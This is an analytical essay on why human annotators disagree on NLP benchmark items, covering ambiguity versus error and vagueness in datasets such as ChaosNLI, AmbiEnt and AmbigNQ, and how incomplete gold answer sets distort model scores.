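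Infrequent mistakes can cause a lot of disagreement. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested crowdworkers on NLI items that had a nearly unanimous answer, and even practised workers gave that answer only about 92 per cent of the time. If five annotators each independently mislabel 8 per cent of clear items, about 34 per cent of those items (1 − 0.92⁵) would have at least one wrong label and so show some disagreement.

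Annotators can also use different standards for entailment. Another item from Nie and colleagues describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. The five presumably pictured the same scene but differed over whether "very likely" is enough for entailment. When Nie and colleagues gave the item to 100 new workers, 93 chose neutral.

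Vagueness can divide annotators in a way that adding more annotators will not resolve. In a third item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Of the 100 workers, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. It is hard to find two distinct readings here. The workers seem to have disagreed about whether gliding counts as falling, or about whether to assume a safe landing.

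Differences in knowledge have the same effect, and Meissner and colleagues name them as a cause of disagreement, along with missing context. Suppose the premise is that a film opened at the Odeon Leicester Square and the hypothesis is that it opened in London. An annotator who knows Leicester Square is in London will choose entailment, and one who doesn't may choose neutral, though both understand the sentences the same way.

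The labelling task can create disagreement by itself. Dumitrache and colleagues give the example of ten workers who describe a sound in their own words. Five write "animal", three write "dog barking", two write "walking", one writes "echo" and one writes "loud". Most of these words could fit the same recording of a dog, so the workers may differ only in what they chose to mention.

Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them haven't thought of a possibility they would accept once it was pointed out. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences such as "she began the book", which leave out what she began to do with it. Its annotators disagreed because they had difficulty imagining a different scenario. Typically only one of the labels was correct, so treating them all as legitimate variation would preserve wrong answers.

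*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2022), a study of questions about images, suggests that annotators often disagree even when a question isn't ambiguous. The study started from questions that earlier researchers had marked as ambiguous. Each had up to ten answers, and the study gave priority to questions whose answers fell into groups of similar size, since a lone odd answer is often just a bad one. Annotators then decided whether people had been answering different underlying questions, such as what species something is and what colour it is. They marked only 307 of 1,249 examples (25 per cent) as ambiguous. In many of the examples that the earlier researchers had marked, the question was clear but the picture didn't contain the answer. Outside the pilots, only one annotator judged each example, so some of the other 942 may have had a second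 reading that the annotator missed.

Calling every spread of labels an ambiguity distribution hides these differences. Meissner and colleagues calculated the distributions for 55,517 of their 91,717 items from a single rating per item, between 0 and 1, of how likely the hypothesis is. Their formula turns a rating of 0.75 into 50 per cent entailment and 50 per cent neutral, although no annotators disagreed.

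Meissner and colleagues found that a model trained on the proportions of labels from five annotators predicted the votes of 100 people more closely than a model trained only on single correct labels. The divergence was about a fifth lower. This is good evidence that the spread isn't random, but it doesn't show that ambiguity is the cause, because disagreement over standards or over the limits of a word such as "tall" is predictable too.

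### How much of the disagreement on Natural Questions is ambiguity?

Annotators' answers on the open-domain version of Natural Questions agree only 49.2 per cent of the time, which Min and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguity. They don't break down the causes, but their gold sets can be used to put a rough upper limit on how much of the disagreement could be due to ambiguity.

Suppose that annotators never make mistakes and choose at random among the answers in the gold set. Two of them will always match on a question with one answer, half the time on a question with two, a third of the time with three, and a quarter of the time with four. Of AmbigNQ's test questions, 44 per cent have one answer, 24 per cent two, 16 per cent three, and 16 per cent four or more. If every question in the last group has exactly four, the expected agreement is

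0.44 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.16 × ⅓ + 0.16 × ¼ ≈ 0.65.

Annotators who chose at random among the listed answers would agree 61 per cent of the time, even if they never matched on questions with four or more answers. Random choice produces the most disagreement possible for a given set of answers, and real annotators who lean towards an obvious reading would match more often. The listed readings therefore explain at most about 39 of the 51 percentage points of disagreement, leaving nearly a quarter unexplained.

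Part of the remainder is probably due to wording. Min and colleagues computed the 49.2 per cent by comparing strings of text, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" would count as different answers. Mistakes presumably account for some of it too. If the gold sets omit valid readings, ambiguity could explain more than this limit allows. The Natural Questions annotators took their answers from Wikipedia pages that Google's search engine had already selected, so they were less likely to disagree over readings that depend on other pages. The estimate is also approximate because AmbigNQ covers only a sample of the questions. "In large part" may still be right, but the 49.2 per cent does not measure ambiguity.

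### Collecting more labels

If disagreement came only from carelessness, collecting more labels would remove it, because careful annotators would outvote the occasional mistake.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied disagreement on nearly 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets. They collected roughly 19,840 ratings from workers, who judged on a scale how far the premise supported the hypothesis. Very often the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. It also persisted when they varied how much context the workers saw, so missing context is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

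Nie and colleagues built a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. It includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two standard NLI datasets. The original five annotators had split three to two on each of these pairs. The other 1,532 items come from a related task in which people choose the likelier of two explanations for a short story.

Nie and colleagues had to exclude careless workers, but they couldn't use disagreement to identify them, since disagreement was what they wanted to measure. They used a separate set of items on which more than 95 per cent of earlier workers had agreed. A new worker had to get five of these right and then pass a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and they blocked anyone who got fewer than 75 per cent of these checks right. For the NLI items, 39.9 per cent of applicants failed the first test, and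 14.1 per cent of workers lost access later.

The 100 workers' majority label differed from the original one for 25 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 32 per cent of the MNLI pairs, so a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most people think. But the workers remained divided on many items, and Nie and colleagues conclude that they understood these items in different, plausible ways. Nie and colleagues say that earlier research had mostly focused on uncertain annotators and noisy data collection. They count Poesio and Artstein's 2005 study of anaphora as part of this research. That study reconsidered how to measure reliability when a word such as "it" could refer to more than one thing. Nie and colleagues instead treat disagreement as a property of the population.

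Their results are strong evidence against carelessness as a general explanation for disagreement. Workers who pass these checks are unlikely to choose the wrong label half the time on the parachute item. But repeated voting can't distinguish ambiguity from vagueness or differing standards, because all three produce stable splits. The screening may also have removed some real variation, since a careful worker with an unusually strict idea of entailment could fail checks based on the usual standard.

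### Asking annotators to reconsider

A label doesn't show why an annotator chose it, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected annotators' reasons and used them to separate errors from legitimate variation. Their four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and the first author, labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. In a second round, each annotator saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

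Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if, in a second round, none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own explanation. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise doesn't give a maximum. A third chose contradiction and the fourth chose entailment, but both later rejected their own explanations, which left neutral as the only valid label.

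Removing rejected labels reduced the variation and raised agreement, here measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that allows for several labels per person.

| Labels kept | Distinct labels across 500 items | Average per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that the annotators who chose them still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
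| Labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators themselves later judged 129 of the 878 labels, or 15 per cent, to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. The 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items, or 26 per cent of the total, so the figure of 188 must include items where an annotator rejected an explanation but the label remained valid on other grounds.

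Much of the variation remained after annotators withdrew the labels they considered mistakes. The first round produced 378 labels beyond one per item, and about two-thirds of these were kept. The rise in agreement to 0.69 is less informative, since removing labels that other annotators reject is almost bound to increase agreement. An annotator may also have withdrawn a good label after reading colleagues' arguments for a different one. In the newspaper item, two of the other annotators accepted an explanation for contradiction that the annotator who wrote it had rejected, so the result can depend on who decides what counts as an error.

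Not all of the remaining variation comes from ambiguity. An annotator who stands by "neutral" for the woman with headphones isn't making a mistake, and one with a looser standard who stands by "entailment" may not be either. To identify ambiguity, researchers would have to read the annotators' explanations and check whether they understood the words differently or drew different conclusions from the same reading.

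The same data can help estimate how much of the variation comes from the annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to VariErr NLI, whose two rounds make it possible to estimate how difficult each item is and how each annotator consistently differs from the others. If one annotator chooses neutral whenever a conclusion is less than certain, that habit will affect dozens of items, and recording each of them as ambiguous would be a mistake. Finding individual errors automatically is harder. In the 2024 tests by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, GPT-4 was the best system at ranking labels by how likely they were to be errors, but people did better.

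### Removing the ambiguity

If ambiguity makes people disagree about a sentence, rewriting it to leave only one reading should end the disagreement. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AmbiEnt.

The researchers wrote or selected 142 of the benchmark's items themselves. To find more, they took existing NLI items on which two annotators had disagreed, grouped each with four similar items, and had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write new pairs on the same pattern. They kept 16,826 of the 104,071 outputs, selecting those for which another model gave at least a 5 per cent probability to more than one label. Thirty-seven linguistics students then annotated 2,616 of these, two students to an item. The students selected every label that a plausible reading would support and, if they selected more than one, wrote a disambiguating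 rewrite for each. The researchers combined the two students' annotations and could add readings that both had missed.

Liu and colleagues discarded any item that either student had rejected, along with pairs that depended on vagueness, such as whether "He is six feet tall" entails "He is tall". This left 1,503 items, and the ones they had chosen by hand brought the total to 1,645, of which 35.2 per cent are labelled ambiguous. They had modelled the new items on ones that divided annotators and then selected those on which a model's predictions were uncertain, yet about two-thirds ended up with a single label. Disagreement helped them find candidates but would have been a poor label for ambiguity. Even specialists found some decisions difficult. When four of the researchers annotated the same 50 items, their agreement (κ) was 0.65 on whether entailment applied and 0.62 on contradiction, but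 only 0.44 on neutral.

Nine crowdworkers then went through each ambiguous item in three steps. First, they chose a single label for the original pair. Next, they saw only the ambiguous sentence, along with three candidate readings, and judged whether each reading was possible. Two candidates were usually the students' rewrites, and the third was a distractor, a similar sentence that a program produced. Finally, they labelled the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

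| Ambiguous sentence and hypothesis | Votes on the original | Votes on one rewrite | Votes on the other rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" / It was not hit | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | "I'm worried": 9 neutral | "I'm sorry to share that": 9 contradiction |
| "John and Anna are married" / They are not a couple | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | "both married": 7 neutral, 2 entailment | "married to each other": 9 contradiction |
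| In March, a couple plan a wedding for "next December" / It will be next year | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment | "the coming December": 9 contradiction |

Across the dataset, κ was 0.12 on the original items and 0.67 on the rewritten ones. This is the best evidence that ambiguity causes disagreement, because the comparison holds much else constant. The same workers, with the same knowledge and standards, labelled nearly the same sentences, and the rewrites are on average only 2.36 words longer than the originals.

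The experiment doesn't show how often disagreement is due to ambiguity, because workers saw only items already labeled ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues had removed the vague ones. Agreement after a rewrite also isn't enough to prove that the original was ambiguous. If someone changed "He is six feet tall" to "He is six feet tall, which is tall for a man", people would agree that he is tall, but the original sentence had only one reading. A good rewrite has to select a meaning the original words already had, and somebody still has to judge whether it does.

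Individual votes on the original items are also hard to interpret. Neither reading of "next December" supports the label "neutral", yet two workers chose it. They may have noticed both readings and used "neutral" to mean they couldn't tell. Other workers may have noticed both and picked one. A κ of 0.12 could arise whether workers each see only one reading or see both and have to choose.

### Recognising a reading and thinking of one

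Workers in the second step marked 96.7 per cent of the students' readings as possible, and on average 93.7 per cent of workers accepted every true reading of a sentence. For 89.7 per cent of the items, the majority accepted all the readings and confirmed their labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that individual people can recognise several readings of a sentence.

But the workers also accepted 46.7 per cent of the distractors. If these were all false readings, the workers accepted readings far too readily, and the 96.7 per cent would be much weaker evidence. The instructions could have encouraged this, since they described the judgement as subjective and asked only whether a reading was possible. Two of the three candidates were normally correct, so a worker who accepted every candidate would usually have been right.

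However, many distractors were probably fair paraphrases. Liu and colleagues made them by machine-translating each sentence into Yoruba and back, which sometimes preserved the meaning. The wedding sentence came back as "It is March, and they are to be married in December", and eight of nine workers reasonably accepted it. A sentence about more interesting seminars next quarter came back as one about "exciting conventions in the next half", which only one of nine accepted. If every distractor resembled one of these two, about 46 per cent would have to be faithful to produce the overall result, which is not implausible for machine translation.

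The two examples suggest that workers were paying attention to meaning, so suggestibility is unlikely to explain most of the 46.7 per cent. But to settle the question, someone would need to sort the distractors into faithful and unfaithful ones, without knowing the workers' answers, and calculate the acceptance rate for each group. It would also help to show workers made-up second readings of sentences that have only one. For now, the 96.7 per cent is good evidence that other people accept the students' readings, but weaker evidence that they can tell a real reading from a false one.

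Recognising a reading is also easier than thinking of it, and most ambiguity labels depend on somebody thinking of it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues thought some of their annotators would probably see only one reading, because different people had already seen different readings of the same images. They didn't measure this directly, but their pilot results were consistent with it. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed 73.5 per cent of the time on which examples were ambiguous. When they sorted the answers by underlying question, the F1 between their groupings averaged 88.4. Neither score corrects for chance and the two aren't on the same scale, so the difference is only suggestive.

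AmbigNQ shows a similar pattern. The generators' lists had an F1 of only 60.8 against each other, yet for 76 per cent of questions all the lists passed validation unchanged. If that includes the 37 per cent of questions that skipped validation because the lists matched, validators accepted every list for about 62 per cent of the questions they saw. Many of these lists must have differed because one generator had missed an answer or worded it differently, rather than because the generators would have rejected each other's answers. When Min and colleagues validated 50 questions themselves, they reached an F1 of 89.0 against the workers.

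Annotators who work alone and without suggestions therefore tend to report too little ambiguity, while those who see a list of candidates may report too much, depending on who made the list and how many of its entries are false. This difference alone can cause two datasets that use the same definition to have different proportions of ambiguous items.

### Agreement without clarity

Because a second reading can be hard to think of, agreement between annotators is weak evidence that a sentence is clear. Suppose a share *q* of people would take the less common reading of a sentence. The chance that *n* independent annotators all take the common one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 10 per cent, this chance is 81 per cent for two annotators, 59 per cent for five and practically zero for 100. But if nearly everyone has the same default reading, as with the release date of the Harry Potter film, *q* is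 close to zero and even 100 annotators may all give the same label.

Annotators can also give the same label for different reasons. If one annotator takes "Clay Matthews" to mean the father and another takes it to mean the son, both will answer "American football", and their matching answers won't show that they read the question differently.

To test whether agreement among five annotators can be trusted, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. They measured the spread of labels by entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly between two labels. The average was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for SNLI pairs that had originally split three to two. A 94 to 6 split has an entropy of about 0.33, so the new annotators mostly agreed too.

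Careless errors at a rate of 8 per cent would produce an entropy of about 0.40, so they could account for all the remaining spread. The unanimous items therefore look as clear on average as they first seemed, although a few of them could still be strongly divided. This supports using agreement among five people to predict what most people will say. It doesn't show that the items have only one reading, because 50 more people who default to the same reading would miss the same alternatives.

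### Dropping contested items

Researchers often respond to disagreement by removing the items that cause it. SNLI and MNLI mark pairs on which no label had a majority, and Meissner and colleagues note that researchers commonly filter these out. Ambiguity benchmarks sometimes exclude contested items too. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) compared methods of detecting ambiguity on questions from AmbigNQ's development set. They labelled a question ambiguous if its annotations consistently gave several answers and unambiguous if they consistently gave one. They removed questions with mixed annotations, then dropped some ambiguous questions at random to balance the classes, leaving 830 of each.

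Nahum and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed for disagreement, but the published figures allow an estimate. Min and colleagues counted about 980 development questions as having one answer, using the shortest list wherever they had accepted several. Nahum and colleagues kept 830 of them. The other 150 or so, between 7 and 8 per cent of the development set, must have had one accepted list with a single answer and another with more. This estimate fits the gap of about 300 questions between the two ways of counting ambiguity in the full dataset, since only the development and test questions had more than one annotator.

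Removing these questions is reasonable because a detector shouldn't lose marks on an item whose correct label is in dispute. But two competent searchers came to different conclusions on these questions, and a validator found both acceptable, so they would show the most about where a model draws the line between ambiguous and clear. A test without them can't measure that, even though a model will encounter such questions when real people use it.

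Dropping contested items can also raise a model's score without improving the model. Nie and colleagues found that the leading models of 2020 were almost always right on items with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on items with low agreement. Meissner and colleagues divided the MNLI part of ChaosNLI into three bands by entropy, and their model's accuracy fell from 67 per cent in the band with the least disagreement to 51 per cent in the band with the most.

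The filter also keeps questions that both generators mislabeled in the same way. If both stopped after finding a film's general release date, the question stays in the dataset labeled "clear". Removing contested items therefore discards some correct "ambiguous" labels because only one person noticed the ambiguity, and it keeps incorrect "clear" labels when both people missed it.

Filtering workers carries a similar risk. Dumitrache and colleagues remove people whose agreement with others falls outside the normal range for a task. They say they aim to catch workers who constantly disagree, not to punish minority views, and they check a sample by hand. But on an ambiguity task, a worker who is unusually good at finding second readings will also disagree with most colleagues most of the time.

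## Valid readings missing from gold sets

When two annotators overlook the same reading, they agree with each other and the gold set is incomplete. Omissions are harder to detect than wrong entries. An annotator can show that an answer belongs in the gold set by pointing to one Wikipedia page that supports it, but showing that nothing is missing would require searching everything in Wikipedia that might bear on the question, under every interpretation of its wording.

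Min and colleagues say that the crucial challenge of their annotation is finding all the distinct answers, and that it is inherently difficult to know whether you have found every reading. Workers can't use the length of a typical list to decide when to stop either, because ambiguous questions in AmbigNQ have anywhere from 2 to 46 listed readings. Stelmakh and colleagues left out the 417 questions with more than six because a coherent paragraph couldn't cover that many readings.

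### Finding answers and judging them

Agreement in AmbigNQ was lower on finding answers than on judging them. The generators, who had to find the answers, scored an F1 of 60.8 against each other on the development questions. Validators mostly had to decide which of the generators' answers to keep, and two of the authors scored an F1 of 89.0 against the workers on a sample of 50 validations.

The generators differed more than their average F1 of 60.8 suggests. Their lists matched exactly on 37 per cent of questions, each of which scores 100. If that share holds for the development questions, the average on the rest was only about 38. Some of the difference is wording, since two workers may copy different phrases for the same answer. But Min and colleagues report that in 24 per cent of questions, one generator missed an answer that the other found or included an invalid one.

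Min and colleagues conclude from the 89.0 that people agree in most cases on which answers are valid. That is a fair conclusion, though 50 questions is a small sample. But agreement doesn't show that the lists are complete. Suppose a question has three readings and both generators find the same two. A worker and an author who each approve those two will have an F1 of 1 with each other, but the gold set will lack the third reading. Validators could run their own searches and may have found some missing answers, but at 15 cents a question they had little reason to search for long.

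Validators also seem to have approved some incomplete lists. By the previous section's estimate, they accepted both a single-answer list and a longer one for roughly 150 of the 2,002 development questions. Unless the extra answers were redundant, the shorter list was missing at least one answer. In these cases, validators may have used "correct" to mean only that a list contained no wrong answers.

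### What a second annotator adds

Suppose a question has three readings and an annotator finds each of them with probability 0.6, independently of the others. One annotator finds all three with probability 0.6³, or 22 per cent. Two annotators both miss a given reading with probability 0.4², or 0.16, so at least one of them finds it with probability 0.84. Together they find all three with probability 0.84³, or 59 per cent. Reaching 97 per cent would take five annotators.

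The yes-or-no label also depends on recall. If a question has two readings, one annotator finds both 36 per cent of the time, and two annotators working together find both 71 per cent of the time. In this model, adding a second annotator would nearly double the number of such questions labelled "ambiguous".

AmbigNQ provides a rough test, because more people worked on each development and test question than on each training question.

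| Questions | Annotators | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One generator | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | Two generators, one validator | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | Two generators, one validator | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

The share of questions with several answers is only slightly higher in the development data (just over 50 per cent) than in the training data (47 per cent). Min and colleagues only presume that single workers' lower recall explains the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. The two sets of questions should also be similar, because both come from the part of Natural Questions in which one person answered each question.

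Differences between questions can matter just as much, however. The test questions went through the same procedure as the development questions, yet 56 per cent of them have several answers. Min and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to how the test set was built. A question entered the open-domain dataset if at least one annotator found a short answer, and development questions had one annotator each while test questions had five. If each annotator has a 50 per cent chance of finding an answer, a question has a 50 per cent chance of entering the development set but a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of entering the test set. Difficult questions are therefore more common in the test set, and they may also be ambiguous more often.

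The counting rule also affects the comparison, since the development figure uses the shortest accepted list. Nahum and colleagues found only 830 development questions that consistently had one answer. Most of the other 1,172, up to 59 per cent of the set, must therefore have had at least one accepted list with several answers. If one such list is enough to count a question as having several answers, the second annotator and the validator add as much as 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 under the published rule.

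Even 12 points is much less than the simple model predicts for questions with two readings. Perhaps annotators find most readings with a probability well above 0.6, and wording accounts for much of the low F1. Or perhaps annotators tend to find and miss the same readings, so a second annotator helps less than the model predicts.

### Estimating what both annotators missed

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count directly. They mark some fish, return them to the lake, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The same reasoning can estimate how many readings two annotators both missed.

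Say that one annotator finds 60 valid readings across a set of questions, a second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second annotator found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If the second annotator finds two-thirds of all readings, then 50 must be two-thirds of the total, which makes the total 75. In general,

estimated total = (first count × second count) / number shared = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

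Together the two annotators found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different readings, so the estimate is that both missed 5.

The method gives a rough estimate of how many AmbigNQ readings both generators missed. When two lists are the same length and contain only valid answers, their F1 equals the share of answers they have in common. An F1 of 60.8 would then mean that each generator found about 61 per cent of the readings and that together they found 1 − 0.39², or about 85 per cent. The other 15 per cent would be missing unless the validator added them. But invalid answers and differences in wording lower the F1, so this estimate of missing readings is too high.

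A more basic problem makes the estimate too low. Capture–recapture assumes that the second annotator is equally likely to find a reading whether or not the first annotator found it. In practice, both annotators find the obvious readings, so their lists overlap heavily even if both miss many obscure ones. Suppose there are 50 obvious readings and 50 obscure ones, and each annotator finds an obvious reading with probability 0.9 and an obscure one with probability 0.2.

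| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of readings | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each annotator | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 2 | 42.5 |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71 readings. The two annotators found 67.5 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about 4, but they actually missed more than 32. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and only after someone has removed invalid answers and matched different wordings of the same answer.

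A comparison in AmbigNQ's appendix has the same limitation. Each question in the open-domain version of Natural Questions already had an answer from an earlier annotator, who can serve as an additional searcher. AmbigNQ's list omitted this earlier answer for 29.4 per cent of the development questions. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and judged AmbigNQ's answers correct in 92 per cent. Most of the mismatches came from wording, answers that change over time, or errors in the older dataset.

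The other four cases were omissions. In two, AmbigNQ lacked a reasonable earlier answer. For example, it lists Henry J. Sitler as the first person to settle Dodge City, while the earlier answer was "civilians". In the other two, the earlier answer was wrong, but AmbigNQ lacked a different, valid answer. For the question of when computers first used chips, it lists only 1962, the year of a prototype, though Min and colleagues say that 1974, the year of the first production use, could also be included.

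Four out of 50 is 8 per cent, and 8 per cent of 29.4 per cent is about 2.4 per cent of all development questions. The comparison mostly tests whether AmbigNQ includes the answer that is easiest to find, because the earlier annotators had generally given one answer each, from a page that Google's search had already selected. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that AmbigNQ includes the other valid answers.

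### Human checks on the gold sets

Min and colleagues found two faulty gold sets among 50 of their best model's outputs. That is 4 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. The figure also doesn't measure how often readings are missing, since the fault in the published example seems to be an extra answer. The question is whether Manchester United or Liverpool has won more trophies, and the gold set gives both clubs, Manchester United for trophies in general and Liverpool for FIFA and UEFA cups.

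An analysis of a model's outputs is most likely to reveal a missing reading when the model outputs that reading, but this model gave more than one answer to a question with a single reference answer in only one of the 50 cases. The question was how many times the Chennai Super Kings, a cricket team, had reached the final of the Indian Premier League. The reference answer was eight, while the model answered eight and seven and got an F1 of 0.67. Min and colleagues note that the eighth final took place only in 2019, so the model may have added an answer that was correct before then.

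Two later projects had people go through AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions, but neither was designed to find missing readings. Stelmakh and colleagues counted a paragraph as complete if it contained all the valid short answers to the questions on AmbigNQ's list, so a complete paragraph could still leave out a reading that AmbigNQ had missed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, built a dataset of clarifying questions that a system could ask to find out what a user meant. InstructGPT wrote one from each set of AmbigNQ readings, and human editors checked it. The editors could mark the original question as unambiguous, revise the clarifying question, or leave it unchanged. They marked 1.5 per cent of the original questions as unambiguous, and the κ between two editors on the validation set was 0.623. Editors could therefore reject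 a false second reading, but they had no specific way to report a missing one.

Both projects started from questions already labelled ambiguous, so they left out the roughly 6,800 that every annotator had treated as clear. A missing reading matters more in those questions because it makes the ambiguity label itself wrong. The 2026 relabelling for QuireQA did include clear questions, and it changed 15 of about 1,074 (1.4 per cent) from unambiguous to ambiguous. However, QuireQA counts a question as ambiguous only if the answers conflict, so a missing reading that AmbigNQ would have counted might not have changed the label.

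AmbigQA-HQ is the most direct recent attempt to complete the gold sets. Tang and colleagues built it for their 2026 study of model-relative ambiguity because they needed a reliable and reasonably complete list of answers for each question. They found that some of AmbigNQ's lists lacked valid readings, and they also found rewrites that were still ambiguous, unsupported readings, different rewrites that led to the same answer, and factual errors. They selected 96 questions from AmbigNQ, wrote four more, and manually corrected and completed the lists. They chose questions that they considered genuinely ambiguous, so the set can't show how often AmbigNQ's lists are incomplete or how many of its "clear" labels are wrong.

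Gold sets also miss valid answers in benchmarks that aren't about ambiguity. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) concerns questions with lists of correct answers. In its error analysis, some answers counted against a language model appeared to be correct but missing from the gold set, and some gold answers seemed to lack support. The researchers revised the gold sets by pooling the original answers with those from every system they were testing, then judging each candidate themselves. Judging a proposed answer is easier than searching for a missing one, but pooling can only recover answers that a person or system has proposed.

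*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) synthesises questions together with their answers, so it doesn't rely on workers to find every answer from scratch. Three annotators used Wikipedia and Wikidata, a structured database, to check whether the answers to a sample of 90 ambiguous and 90 unambiguous questions were accurate and complete. This check is better than validating only the listed answers, but it would still miss a reading that neither source covers.

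### Using models to find missing answers

Models can search far more questions for missing answers than paid annotators can, and Min and colleagues used this in a training method called co-training. The older open-domain dataset recorded one answer for most questions, but they assumed that many had others. They trained six models on AmbigNQ, then gave each one questions from the older dataset with their recorded answers and had it add any further answers. If at least four of the six produced the same additional answer, they treated it as missing from the dataset and added it to the training data. If no model added anything, they kept the question as a single-answer example. They then trained new models on the enlarged data and repeated the process.

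On questions with several answers, co-training reached an F1 of 31.7 on the development set and 26.0 on the test set, compared with 29.8 and 24.5 for an ordinary ensemble. The gain suggests that some of the added answers were valid, since training on them helped the models match answer lists written by people. But all six models learned from AmbigNQ's training lists, so they may have learned to miss the same readings as its annotators.

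Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2SEARCH*, used a similar idea to estimate how many questions in standard benchmarks have valid answers that the gold set lacks. Five models with a search tool answered each question repeatedly. The researchers kept a model's answers to a question only if at least one of its attempts had produced the reference answer, and they removed answers equivalent to the reference. Four other language models then judged whether the search results supported each remaining answer, and an answer counted if at least three judged it supported.

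By this method, 7.0 per cent of questions in TriviaQA have a valid alternative answer, compared with 11.1 per cent in HotpotQA, 12.7 per cent in Natural Questions, 14.7 per cent in PopQA and 19.7 per cent in MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions require several steps, and each step can introduce a second reading. One question is who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released records on Warner-owned and Sony-owned labels, but the benchmark accepts only Warner.

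Zhang, Niu and colleagues call these rates a coarse estimation. To choose the voting rule, they applied the method to training questions, and two of them checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold. The last column is the number of accepted answers multiplied by the share those two judged valid.

| Minimum votes for "supported" | Candidates accepted | Authors judged valid | Estimated valid candidates |
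|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| Two of four | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| Three of four | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| Four of four | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

The authors judged nearly all the answers accepted at the chosen threshold of three votes to be valid, but this threshold also rejects about half of the valid candidates that at least one verifier accepted. The 96 per cent figure is good evidence that the accepted answers are correct, but it doesn't indicate whether the method finds most of the alternatives.

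Comparison with human annotation suggests that the automatic method misses some valid readings. AmbigNQ's annotators found several answers for about half of the Natural Questions items they examined, while the automatic method's rate was 12.7 per cent. The definitions differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure omissions. The automatic rate also seems to rise with the number of attempts. Each model made sixteen attempts at the training questions, where the rate was 19.3 per cent for Natural Questions and 27.6 per cent for MuSiQue. The benchmark estimates used six attempts and gave lower rates for both datasets. However, the rate for 2Wiki was slightly higher with six attempts, and the training and benchmark questions were different, so the number of attempts may not be the only cause.

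Some of the alternatives are doubtful, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. The instructions told verifiers to check only whether the search results supported an answer, and to accept any answer that chose one reasonable reading. Verifiers didn't have to decide whether the answer represented a separate reading. For a question about where someone died, the reference is Constantinople and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. AmbigNQ might list both, but QuireQA would treat them as the same place at two levels of detail.

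Another question asks who ranked Islamic philosophy's most influential figure among the greatest thinkers. The reference answer is George Sarton, who said this of Avicenna. The alternative answer is Oliver Leaman, because he called Mulla Sadra arguably the most important and influential philosopher in the Muslim world of the last four hundred years. That is a different claim, and it covers only part of the history of Islamic philosophy. The example comes from the model trained by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, who describe its answers as supported by evidence.

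A language model can also judge a question's wording without looking for a second answer. Huang and colleagues used a classifier of this kind and found that between 16 and over 60 per cent of the questions in several widely used benchmarks were underspecified. These higher figures aren't estimates of missing answers, because an underspecified question may still have only one answer that anyone can find.

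### How omissions affect scores

Suppose a gold set has two answers and a model gives both, plus a valid third. The model's precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. A model that gives only the two listed answers gets an F1 of 1. Incomplete gold sets therefore penalise models for finding valid answers that the annotators missed.

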